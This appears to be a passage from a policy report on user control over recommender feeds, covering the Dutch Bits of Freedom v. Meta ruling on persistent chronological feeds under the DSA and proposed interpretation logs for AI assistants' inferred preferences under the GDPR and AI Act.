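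*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) draws on people who work at platforms, most of whom said that no more than a few percent of users actively used ranking controls other than following accounts. But in the 2023 YouTube survey, 56% of respondents knew about the "Not interested" button, and 83% of those who knew about it and had received unwanted recommendations had used it. The figures are compatible, because someone who has pressed the button only once has used it but isn't an active user.

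People can give more feedback when a control is easier to use. Participants who saw Mozilla's one-click button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos, compared with 37 for those who had only YouTube's own controls. The difference wasn't statistically significant because participants varied so much. When Mozilla left out the heaviest users, the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference was significant. Instagram's labels on posts might also increase feedback.

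Copied accounts would be a good way to test whether editing the list works. Researchers could train an Instagram account on running and several related interests, copy it many times, and divide the copies into four groups. They would remove "running" from the list in the first group, reject running videos individually in the second, skip them in the third, and keep watching them in the fourth. They would need their own way of identifying running videos, because Instagram's labels might miss a running video about knees.

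They would then measure the share of running videos in Reels, Explore and the main feed after a day, a week and two months. Some accounts that had removed the topic would start watching occasional running videos again, to test whether the removal lasted. If the share of running videos fell in all three places and stayed low, the edit would have changed the recommendations as well as the label. If only posts labelled "running" disappeared, the list would poorly describe what the system was using to make recommendations.

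Tests with automated accounts can't show whether people like the result, so a second test would need real users. Researchers could show each person two unlabelled feeds side by side, one that followed their edits and one that didn't, much as *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) did with posts ranked by people's values and by engagement. Only the companies can easily report how many users open the list, how many change it, and how many changes still affect the feed a month later.

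### Should clicks or words count for more?

The platforms have a serious argument for relying on behaviour. People can't ask for things they don't know exist, and the runner may never have thought of typing "pottery". Mosseri adds that recommendations help creators with no audience find one, and that Instagram users share recommended posts in private messages billions of times a day. Meta (2022) also said that likes and interactions gave it billions of examples to learn from, far more than explicit feedback did.

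Watching a video doesn't show why someone watched it, as Brown's six explanations for a twelve-second view illustrated. Mosseri also acknowledges that as recommendations took over the main feed, following an account stopped being an effective way to choose what to see.

Experiments suggest that what users say they want and what they engage with can produce very different feeds. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) compared news feeds that young adults had arranged themselves with one designed to maximise engagement. On a measure of ranking similarity, the participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed less than randomly ordered feeds did, so participants tended to give lower ranks to content that drives engagement. Their feeds exposed them to opposing political views about as much as the engagement feed did, which is some evidence against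 the fear that people would choose an echo chamber. These results don't show that participants would have enjoyed their own feeds more after a month.

In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants who were interviewed about what they wanted preferred the feed based on that interview 48% of the time and a baseline feed 29% of the time, with no preference in the rest. A separate group, who set out their preferences manually in a structured format, preferred their feed 33% of the time and the baseline 28%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

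This suggests that the benefit of stated preferences depends heavily on how a system asks for them. Instagram's list of topics seems closer to the manual format than to the interview. It can record that the runner wants fewer videos about running, but an interviewer could ask why and learn that she would welcome videos about recovery. Facebook's option to describe preferences in one's own words may come closer to the interview, if the system asks good questions.

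A platform can also ask people about individual videos and use the answers to interpret everyone's behaviour. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on surveys about whether videos match people's interests. According to a summary by Endigest, only 48.3% of the interests previously inferred from watch time and likes were true interests. Facebook now modestly boosts videos that the model predicts will interest someone and demotes those it predicts won't.

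Meta reports that this led to more niche content and more likes, shares and follows, so asking people what they want doesn't have to reduce engagement. It also helps with low use, because the model applies the survey answers to people who never took part. The runner might get a better feed without using any controls, but she couldn't see or correct what the model had predicted about her.

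## Bits of Freedom v. Meta and the right to a choice that persists

Instagram users can edit the list of interests the app has inferred about them. In the European Union, users can also switch to a feed that doesn't rely on an inferred profile, but Meta's apps used to undo that choice whenever someone closed and reopened them. In 2025 Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, took Meta to court over this and won.

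Bits of Freedom didn't ask the court to ban profiling. Its policy lead, Rejo Zenger, told Jahangir for *What a Dutch Court Ruling Against Meta Signals for Private DSA Enforcement* (2025) that a profiled feed isn't inherently bad, but that users should be able to choose a different one.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. The case turned on three of its articles:

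- Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling. A feed that shows posts from followed accounts in date order is one way to comply.
- Article 27(3) applies when a platform offers more than one way of ranking content. Users must be able "to select and to modify at any time their preferred option", and the control must be directly and easily accessible in the part of the app that shows the ranked content.
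- Article 25 bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Such designs are known as dark patterns.

Smaller platforms don't have to offer a feed without profiling. But DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025) says any platform that offers a choice of feeds should now expect to have to remember the user's choice.

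None of the three articles says explicitly that a choice must last. *Complaint against Meta Platforms*, which Bits of Freedom, Convocation Research + Design, EDRi and GFF sent to the Irish regulator in April 2025, derives this requirement from the wording of Article 27(3). People normally "select" something once, and a right to "modify" the selection at any time would be pointless if the app discarded it at every restart.

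The complaint also cites Article 25(3), which lets the European Commission issue guidance on certain practices, including repeatedly asking users to make a choice they have already made. Meta reversed the choice without asking again, which Bits of Freedom considers worse. That seems right, since a user can dismiss a repeated question and keep the setting.

### How Meta's setting worked

Meta had offered chronological feeds since March 2022, but they were hard to find. According to Bits of Freedom's *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025), an extract from its claim, Instagram's Android app showed only the Instagram logo, with no sign that tapping it revealed other feeds. On Facebook, users had to open a menu and choose "Feeds". According to the earlier complaint, reaching the chronological feed there took four steps on a phone and three on a computer, while the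 profiled feed appeared as soon as the user opened Facebook.

The chronological feed also lacked direct messages and the activity overview, so users had to go back to the profiled feed to reach them. Similarly, when a user sorted one post's comments by date, the next post's comments would appear in profiled order again.

Suppose a woman opens Facebook on her phone ten times a day. Avoiding the profiled feed every time would take her 40 steps. If she avoids it three times and gives up the other seven, Facebook's records will show her using the profiled feed on 70% of her visits. Someone studying those records might conclude that she prefers it, although she never chose it.

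### The October 2025 ruling

After the organisations filed their complaint, the Dutch government fell and an election was set for October 29, 2025. The regulators could have taken months, so Bits of Freedom began summary proceedings, a fast procedure in which a Dutch judge can issue provisional orders. The Amsterdam District Court heard the case on September 22 and ruled on October 2.

One issue was whether people who moved to another part of the app had chosen to return to the profiled feed. Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* quotes the court's reasoning that selecting a feed without profiling takes an active step, so it isn't plausible that moving around the app is a deliberate decision to undo it.

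The calculation about the reader who stops early supports the court. People who still want the chronological feed open their messages about as often as people who no longer want it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. When a user opens their messages, Meta therefore learns almost nothing about whether they have changed their mind.

Normal use of the app undid the choice, so users had to keep making it. The court found it plausible that this would lead to "choice fatigue", in which people tire of repeating a choice. It concluded that the reset significantly interfered with users' autonomy and was a dark pattern.

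The court also examined whether users could easily find the option on each screen. The table summarises its findings, as reported in CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose*.

| Screen | Could users easily choose a feed without profiling? |
|---|---|
| Instagram home, iPhone and web | Yes, by switching from "For you" |
| Instagram home, Android | No, the logo hid the option |
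| Instagram comments | Yes |
| Instagram Reels | No, users had to find a hidden switch or swipe first |
| Facebook home | No, the option was in a separate menu |
| Facebook comments | Yes |
| Facebook Reels | No, Meta offered no such option |

The court gave Meta two weeks to make users' choices persist when they moved around the app or reopened it. Meta also had to make the option easy to reach on the four screens that had failed. It would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day it didn't fully comply, up to €5 million.

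Bits of Freedom had asked for more, including a "Profiled" label on profiled feeds, a pop-up telling users they had a choice, and a better explanation of how Meta weighs the factors in its ranking. The court refused these requests. The label and the pop-up would have been especially useful to people who didn't know another feed existed.

### Meta's arguments

Meta said that it had already made major changes to comply with the DSA and had told Dutch users how to browse without personalisation, PYMNTS reports. Meta also argued that the European Commission should handle the matter, because cases in national courts threaten the EU's single market. Meta has a point, since an EU-wide law should give people the same rights in Belgium as in the Netherlands, and this ruling applies only to Dutch users.

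Zenger answered that courts, national regulators and the Commission can all enforce the DSA without waiting for one another. Meta could also have avoided the difference between countries by offering the new setting throughout the EU.

Meta also told the court that the changes would take at least six to twelve months, and that any order should expire after the election, which was only weeks away. If the court had accepted both arguments, the order would have expired before Meta had to change anything. Fabbri takes this as a sign that Meta didn't intend to comply at all. That may be too harsh, because lawyers routinely make arguments meant to work separately.

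Meta had more success when it asked the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) to suspend the order. It said the changes affected the core of both systems and required privacy and security checks, testing, and approval by Apple and Google. Bits of Freedom replied that a temporary fix would be quicker. It had also pointed out that X, LinkedIn and Bluesky already remembered users' choices. The court decided that a temporary fix would save little time and carry much greater risks, and suspended the order until December 31.

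The court announced this on October 28, the day before the election, so the Dutch voted without the protection that Bits of Freedom had gone to court early to get.

Meta made most of the changes on January 6, 2026, about three months after the ruling. The appeal court later acknowledged that the two-week deadline was unrealistic, but Meta's estimate of at least six months was also much too high.

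### The appeal and the remaining 4%

About 4% of users didn't get the new interface in January. Meta told the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) that they would have to wait until mid-March because it was still finding and fixing technical problems. Bits of Freedom said in its claim that Facebook has about 9.9 million Dutch users and Instagram about 8.2 million. If 4% of each platform's users were affected, that would be roughly 400,000 people on Facebook and 330,000 on Instagram, with some overlap.

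According to Bits of Freedom (2026), Meta withdrew all its substantive objections one working day before the appeal hearing. Meta did not concede that it had broken the law, and said it would argue the point in full proceedings instead. A spokesperson told Reuters that Meta was confident it complied with the DSA.

The appeal judgment of March 10, 2026 therefore dealt mainly with the urgency of the case and the size of the penalty. The court upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would reach the new maximum after 100 days instead of 50, and further delay would add nothing to the penalty. Bits of Freedom had asked for a maximum of €100 million, which would have taken 1,000 days to reach.

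The court rejected one of Bits of Freedom's arguments, that the small "v" next to "For you" on iPhones didn't make it clear enough that users could switch feeds. It accepted Meta's explanation that the symbol is a downward arrow, commonly used for menus. Asking a few dozen Instagram users to find the chronological feed would have been a better test.

Checking whether Meta had complied took months. In Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026), Zenger describes testing the apps repeatedly with help from users and technical experts. Meta was introducing the changes in stages and often showed different groups different versions of the same screen. When testers saw an unexpected screen, they couldn't tell whether it was an experiment, a bug or a breach of the order.

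By August 26, 2026, Bits of Freedom had concluded that Meta now seemed to be complying with every order. The two sides were still discussing whether Meta had complied on time, which affects whether it owes a penalty.

Meta has also taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which reviews whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but doesn't reconsider the facts. The Supreme Court doesn't appear to have ruled as of early December 2026. Fabbri warns that if Meta wins, Dutch users may end up back on the version used in the rest of the EU.

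### What the Commission has done

The Commission could require the same changes across the EU, but it hasn't issued official guidance on how platforms should comply with Article 27(3). It has taken several other steps against Meta and TikTok:

- In July 2026 it issued preliminary findings that Meta hadn't properly assessed the risks of addictive design, including highly personalised recommendations.
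- In early November it told TikTok to change its "For You" feed because of a "rabbit hole effect", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).
- On November 30 it made Meta's promises to improve its reporting and complaints systems legally binding.
- On December 3 it issued preliminary findings about scam advertisements, which European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) sets out.

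The July findings are the closest to the Dutch case, but they concern how the profiled feed affects people's wellbeing, while the Dutch court considered whether people could leave it. If the Commission eventually makes Meta change the profiled feed itself, the change could help users who never open their settings.

### A way out of the profile

Dutch News' *Court tells Meta to give Dutch users algorithm-free feed option* (2025) describes the ruling as letting users set a chronological feed as the default. That default applies only to their own accounts, so anyone who does nothing still gets the profiled feed.

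The ruling also doesn't help users correct what Meta has inferred about them. Suppose the injured runner lives in Utrecht and switches Instagram to the chronological feed. Instagram stops recommending running videos, but if she follows her running club, she still sees its training photos. She also loses the recommendations she liked, such as the pottery videos.

The court's orders do not require Meta to delete or correct her inferred profile. If she returns to "For you" in the spring, Instagram may still treat her as a keen runner, and she would need the interest list to change that.

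The orders protect a user's choice of recommendation system, so they probably don't cover a request for fewer running videos within the profiled feed. Article 27(3) itself might protect such a request, but this seems unsettled. If it does, Meta might have to explain why some requests on Facebook lose their effect after a while.

The missing functions are unresolved too. Bits of Freedom complained that users of the chronological feed lost direct access to their messages, but it didn't ask for an order on this point, so neither court ruled on it. A user's choice of feed can therefore last and still come with a worse version of the app. People might then return to the profiled feed to get to their messages rather than because they want its recommendations.

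### How many Dutch users switched?

Neither Meta nor a regulator appears to have published how many Dutch users chose the chronological feed after January 2026. Days after the ruling, DLA Piper asked whether people would switch, and Fabbri still treats the question as open after the July 2026 findings. The Commission also lacks good data, and in August 2025 it invited bids for research on how often users change their recommender settings, including how often they switch to a feed without profiling.

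Meta could probably use its own records to measure how much the new design increased use of the chronological feed. For about two months, 4% of users kept the old interface while the rest had the new one. Comparing the two groups would show the design's effect if Meta picked the 4% at random, but the comparison would be less reliable if it picked them because their phones had technical problems.

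The share of visits that use the chronological feed would be a better measure of a lasting choice's effect than the number of people who have ever used the feed. The woman who opens Facebook ten times a day was already using it on three visits, and with a lasting choice she could use it on all ten. That increase would not change the number of people who have ever used the feed. Meta could also measure the share of people who still use the feed a month after choosing it.

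The number of people who keep the chronological feed may well be small, given how few use other ranking controls. If 2% of Instagram's Dutch users kept it, that would be about 164,000 people. That would be a good result for a single lawsuit, but about 8 million people would still have the profiled feed.

### Complaints about what a feed shows

Bits of Freedom could sue because Meta had failed to offer a choice that the law requires. A user whose only complaint is that their recommendations don't match their preferences has a weaker case, because the DSA doesn't require recommendations to be accurate.

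Article 20 makes platforms run an internal complaints system, and Article 21 lets users take disputes to certified bodies outside the company. Both mainly cover moderation decisions that a post or account is illegal or breaks the platform's rules. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) explains that Meta's complaints system is for users challenging the removal or demotion of a post. Under Meta's new commitments, these users will get a text box for their arguments and be able to attach three files.

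So a potter can complain if Instagram demotes their video because it judged that the video breaks its rules. But if Instagram never shows the video to the runner because it predicts that she cares only about running, neither of them can use this route, since Instagram has only predicted her interests and hasn't found anything wrong with the video.

Even when Article 21 applies, the outside body's decision isn't binding. Zenger recommends this route when a platform has wrongly taken down a post, because ordinary users can easily use it. For a design that affects everyone, he sees a choice between a court, which can act quickly but only in one country, and the Commission, which is slower but can act for the whole EU.

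Going to court is also expensive. The district court ordered Meta to pay Bits of Freedom €2,143 in costs, and Zenger says the organisation had to raise substantial funds for its lawyers at short notice. If it had lost, it might also have had to pay some of Meta's costs. Few individuals would take that risk to correct what their feed shows them.

### Do these duties apply to chatbots?

The DSA's rules on recommender systems probably don't apply to chatbots like ChatGPT for the most part. The DSA defines a recommender system as one that an online platform uses to suggest or prioritise information in its interface. It defines an online platform as a service that stores content for its users and makes it available to the public at their request. A private conversation with ChatGPT doesn't fit this second definition well, because the answer goes to one person.

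Golunova (2025), in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*, notes that the duty to offer an option without profiling also applies to very large search engines. If the Commission classed a chatbot that searches the web as a very large search engine, the chatbot might therefore have to offer search results that ignore the user's profile. But the definition of a recommender system mentions only online platforms, so it isn't clear how far this duty would extend to the chatbot's written answers.

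Users of AI assistants have had problems much like the one in the Dutch case. For example, OpenAI accidentally shortened ChatGPT's "Extended" thinking time. Article 27(3) probably gave those users no right to have their choice restored.

Extending the rule to settings like that one would be fairly simple, because a user who picks "Extended" from a menu has made a clear choice. Requests typed into a chat are harder. The woman who asked ChatGPT for a meal plan without lentils had also made a choice, but ChatGPT mistakenly kept applying it after the one visit from her brother that she meant it for.

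## Logs of interpretation and the legal right to see and correct them

The woman who asked for a lentil-free meal plan can see "User dislikes lentils" in ChatGPT's memory, but not why ChatGPT inferred a lasting dislike from one request or whether it considered that she might be cooking for someone else. An interpretation log would record both. No major assistant appears to offer users one, although European law gives people rights to some of the same information.

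### What an entry would contain

If ChatGPT kept such a log, its entry for her March request might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request | March 3: "Plan a week of vegetarian dinners without lentils" |
| Evidence used | This request only |
| Reading chosen | She dislikes lentils (60%) |
| Alternatives passed over | She wants a week without them (25%); she is cooking for someone who dislikes them (15%) |
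| Default applied | Rule 12: remember a dislike if it is more likely than not |
| Answers affected | 12, from March 10 to June 8 |
| Later correction | June 9: "I like lentils. The March plan was for my brother." |

Software can log alternative interpretations only if it generates them before choosing one. Jiang and colleagues' software already does this, so it would only have to save the candidates it discards. A developer could instead ask the model afterwards what else it had considered, but the model might make up a plausible answer, and models' stated reasons are often incomplete. It would be safer to write the log entry first and have the model work from the interpretation recorded there.

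An assistant interprets something in almost every message, so the log needs a threshold. One sensible rule is to log an interpretation when it will carry over into later chats, or when a different one would have noticeably changed the answer. If entries were as common as saved memories in Dash and colleagues' data (about 9% of messages), someone who sends 20 messages a day would collect about 650 a year. Nobody will read them all, but a user who dislikes an answer only needs the entry that explains it.

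### How a user, a reviewer and an auditor would use it

In June, the woman gets a soup recipe "without lentils, as you prefer" and follows a link from it to the March entry. She recognises the third reading and selects it, which is easier than working out what went wrong and writing a correction. The system can then stop treating the 12 affected answers as further evidence that she dislikes lentils. Without the log, she would have to find those chats herself.

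Suppose ChatGPT leaves out lentils again in July and she appeals to an employee with the authority to investigate. The reviewer opens the July log entry. If it cites the March chat and ignores her June correction, the system is not giving corrections priority over old evidence. If it cites her request for a ten-minute dinner, ChatGPT may have left lentils out because they take too long to cook. The reviewer can distinguish these cases by reading two or three log entries, without reading the rest of her chats.

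An auditor would look at Rule 12 across many users, with their names removed. Suppose the rule has produced 10,000 remembered dislikes and users have corrected 150 of them. The auditor asks 400 randomly chosen users about the rule's reading, and 35% say it is wrong. That implies about 3,500 errors, of which users corrected about 4%. A developer who counted only corrections might conclude that the rule is wrong 1.5% of the time.

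The log would also help the auditor find the cause. If the software had given these readings an average probability of 60%, and 65% were right, its probabilities were fairly accurate. The fault would then be in Rule 12, which turns a 60% guess into a lasting preference.

### The records that exist now

Companies already keep records that contain parts of this information.

| Record | What it holds | Who can read it | What it lacks |
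|---|---|---|---|
| Technical trace | The text sent to the model, the tools it used and its output | The developer's staff | Alternatives, unless the software wrote them out |
| Reasoning summary | A shortened account of the model's reasoning | Users, in products that display it | Anything the reasoning or the summary left out |
| Memory summary and Sources | The current profile and some of the material behind an answer | The user | How ChatGPT got from the material to its conclusion |
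| Version history of saved memories | Earlier versions of the list | Users on some ChatGPT plans | Why an entry changed |

Developers use traces to find faults and control costs. A trace of the June answer would probably show that the software had retrieved "User dislikes lentils", which the woman might not learn from Sources. The trace wouldn't show why that sentence was in her memory.

Users can see Sources in their own conversations, but OpenAI omits them from conversations shared by link, so a friend or a consumer organisation can't use the link to check which memories shaped an answer.

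### Data protection rights over a reading

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, and includes predictions about "personal preferences". An assistant's inferred profile therefore falls within it. Four rights are the most relevant:

- Access (Article 15). People can ask whether a company holds data about them and get a copy.
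- Rectification (Article 16). They can have inaccurate data corrected, or add a statement to incomplete data.
- Objection (Article 21). They can object to profiling that a company justifies by its own "legitimate interests". The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. This right doesn't apply if the company relies on a contract or on the user's consent, though users can withdraw consent.
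- Review of automated decisions (Article 22). When a computer alone makes a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, people can generally ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The ChatGPT records that Dash and colleagues studied came from access requests and contained both the system's interpretation and the user's prompt behind it, two of the fields in the example. But the right of access covers only data that a company holds, so users can't use it to get a list of alternative interpretations that nobody recorded. If OpenAI kept an interpretation log, users could probably demand their own entries.

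Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019), in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, warned that companies could avoid having to notify people about inferences by drawing the inferences themselves, because the GDPR's notification duties seemed to cover only data collected from the person or obtained from someone else. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since closed this gap in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which confirmed that one of these duties extends to data a company generates itself. But Wachter and Mittelstadt also point out that a notice need only give categories of data, so a company could write "food preferences" and the woman would still have to ask to learn about the lentils.

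### Can an inferred preference be inaccurate?

If a log contains the false entry "User dislikes lentils", it is unsettled whether the user has a legal right to correct it. Lawyers disagree about whether the right to rectification covers a company's conclusions about a person as well as the facts behind them.

In 2017, the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on Peter Nowak's exam script were Nowak's personal data. But Wachter and Mittelstadt read the judgment as giving him no right to correct what the comments said. The Advocate General, who advises the court, reasoned that a comment records the examiner's opinion, so it needs no correction even if the opinion is unjustified. By the same logic, "User dislikes lentils" would be accurate because it correctly records what ChatGPT concluded.

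The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, held that people can rectify a profile as well as the data used to create it. Its example was a prediction that a patient will develop heart disease. Nobody can check such a prediction yet, but the patient could still add information to it.

Wachter and Mittelstadt expect courts to consider what the data is for. Letting candidates correct their exam answers would defeat the purpose of an exam, and a borrower's view of their own reliability won't override the bank's. They suggest a right to correct inferences is more likely where the two sides aren't adversaries. An assistant fits that description well because it stores preferences to serve the user. The woman's dislike, like an estimate of her income, is also easy to check by asking her, whereas a label such as "high-risk borrower" can't be checked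 that way.

The injured runner would have more difficulty with Instagram. "Likes running videos" may be false, but the system may also store a prediction that she will watch them, which may be correct. She would have to object to the profiling instead of asking for a correction. A similar problem could arise if an assistant kept only the March chat and inferred the dislike again each time. The woman would have no false statement to correct, even though every meal plan left out lentils.

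Wachter and Mittelstadt's proposed right to reasonable inferences would address whether a company had good enough grounds for an inference, rather than whether it is true. The right would cover inferences that threaten someone's privacy or reputation, or that are hard to verify and are used in important decisions. The company would have to explain in advance why the data is an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the company's purpose, and whether the data and methods are reliable. People could then challenge an unreasonable inference.

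The EU hasn't adopted this right, and an inferred dislike of lentils would hardly qualify, though a conclusion that the woman is depressed might. The standard is still useful for judging Rule 12, because a single request is weak evidence of a lasting dislike, even if the guess turns out to be right. A log that records the evidence and the rule would let someone apply that standard.

### The refused phone contract

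In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had used an automated system to judge that she couldn't afford it. The company told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight. According to the Austrian court handling the case, the information she received suggested that she was creditworthy.

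The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, which is a legal version of the demand for faithfulness. If the company's real assessment differed from the one it had described to her, the company had to explain the difference.

The explanation also has to be understandable, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The Court suggested that it might be sufficient to tell the customer how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. That is a counterfactual explanation, so Huang and Grote's worry about selective counterfactuals applies.

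An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the customer to be able to check Dun & Bradstreet's explanation. The company would have had to give her its formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice was more cautious about other people's data and trade secrets. It held that the company must give the disputed material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see. It also held that an Austrian law was incompatible with the GDPR because it generally denied access whenever disclosure would compromise a trade secret.

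The ruling applies only to decisions covered by Article 22. The law firm Arthur Cox, in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, notes that the Court had already interpreted this category broadly in 2023. A credit score counts as a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract. The ruling itself involved a €10 phone contract, which suggests that the stakes needn't be enormous. Leaving lentils out of a meal plan almost certainly wouldn't qualify, but a profile that describes someone as careless with money could if a bank's software relied on it to refuse a loan.

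Even a clear right can take years to enforce. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law, but the customer was still trying to get her explanation when the Court of Justice ruled in February 2025.

### Logging and explanation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classes as high-risk. Some are safety components of products covered by Annex I, such as lifts, and others have sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education and credit scoring. Annex III doesn't list ordinary meal planning.

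Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs are meant to help companies and regulators spot risks and monitor how a system is working. The article doesn't require a record of the interpretations a system considered, and it doesn't entitle the people affected to see the logs.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives those people the right to ask the organisation using the system to explain the AI's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers the systems in Annex III, except those for critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the right in Article 22 of the GDPR, this one can apply when an employee makes the final decision using the AI's output. It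 doesn't apply where EU law already provides the same right.

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. The logging duty now applies from December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and from August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

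One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards.

Article 86 kept its original start date of August 2, 2026, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027. It is therefore unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

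The amended Act also strengthens the European Commission's AI Office, which can order companies under its supervision to explain their systems and retain documents. This could give investigators some of the information an auditor would want from an interpretation log, but only to check compliance with the Act.

### What an ordinary user could invoke

If the woman lives in the EU, these are her options for the lentils:

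| Right | Could she use it? |
|---|---|
| Access | Yes, but she would get the alternatives only if OpenAI had recorded them |
| Rectification | Probably, though its application to inferences is unsettled |
| Objection | Only if OpenAI relies on legitimate interests to build the profile |
| Explanation and review of an automated decision | No, because the effect on her is too small |
| AI Act logs | No, because the system isn't high-risk and the logs aren't for users |
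| AI Act explanation | No, for lack of a high-risk system and a significant effect |

A user can edit a line she sees in the memory summary much more quickly than she can get it corrected through a formal request, which a company normally has a month to answer. An access request is more useful for finding out what the summary omits.

Few disputes of this kind will reach a court. Schmude and colleagues note that the laws don't translate the rights they grant into requirements for systems, and that courts couldn't handle every challenge. People will mostly depend on whatever procedures companies and public bodies set up.

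The right of access may also become weaker. The Commission has proposed separate changes to the GDPR, and the original text would let companies refuse requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the changes would weaken the rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers, for example, have used access requests to defend their rights at work. A request to check whether a profile is accurate should be harder to refuse, since checking accuracy is one of the purposes of data protection law.

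The changes aren't law yet. The national governments agreed their position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and will next negotiate with the Parliament. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the governments want to keep the existing definition of personal data. A narrower definition might exclude some inferred preferences.

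### The log as a sensitive profile

An interpretation log would contain guesses that the system rejected, and some of these could be more sensitive than the interpretation it chose. Suppose a user asks for a good alcohol-free wine. She may be pregnant, recovering from alcoholism, observing a religious rule or driving home. An assistant that keeps a log could store several guesses about her health and religion, most of them false, when it might otherwise have just recommended a wine.

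If each log entry held three interpretations, each with an independent 7% chance of containing specially protected data (the rate Dash and colleagues found in saved memories), about 20% of entries would contain some (1 − 0.93³). The real figure could be higher or lower, since interpretations of the same request are related. Logging adds to the privacy risk even if the company already has the chats, because a hacker, an investigator or a jealous partner can search a list of conclusions more easily than years of conversation.

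The simplest protection is to record less. The assistant only needs to determine whether the user wants alcohol-free wine tonight or from now on, not why she wants it. If the log entry lists both readings, she can correct a mistake. The same approach would work for the lentils and would keep the brother's tastes out of his sister's log until she chose to mention them.

Deleting log entries quickly would limit the damage from a leak, but a reading can affect answers long after the system adopts it. If the log deleted entries after 30 days, the period for which OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories, the March entry would be gone before the woman needed it in June. A better rule would keep the chosen reading and its evidence for as long as the assistant uses them, and delete the alternatives after a month. In June, the assistant could suggest new alternatives from the March chat, but these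 wouldn't show the auditor what the system considered in March.

Storing the log on the user's phone would keep the company from building a central collection of logs. The phone could send only the interpretations needed for each request and, with the user's permission, report how often she corrects interpretations based on Rule 12. An auditor could then count corrections without seeing anyone's log entries. But the company would still see each interpretation when using it, and anyone who could unlock the phone might be able to read the whole log.

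Alternatively, the company could give each user a digitally signed copy of every entry and delete its own. The signature would let a reviewer confirm that nobody had altered the entry, and the user could decide which entries to show. An employer or a border official could still pressure the user into handing over the rest. Because people rarely save records until they expect a dispute, the app would have to save the copies automatically.
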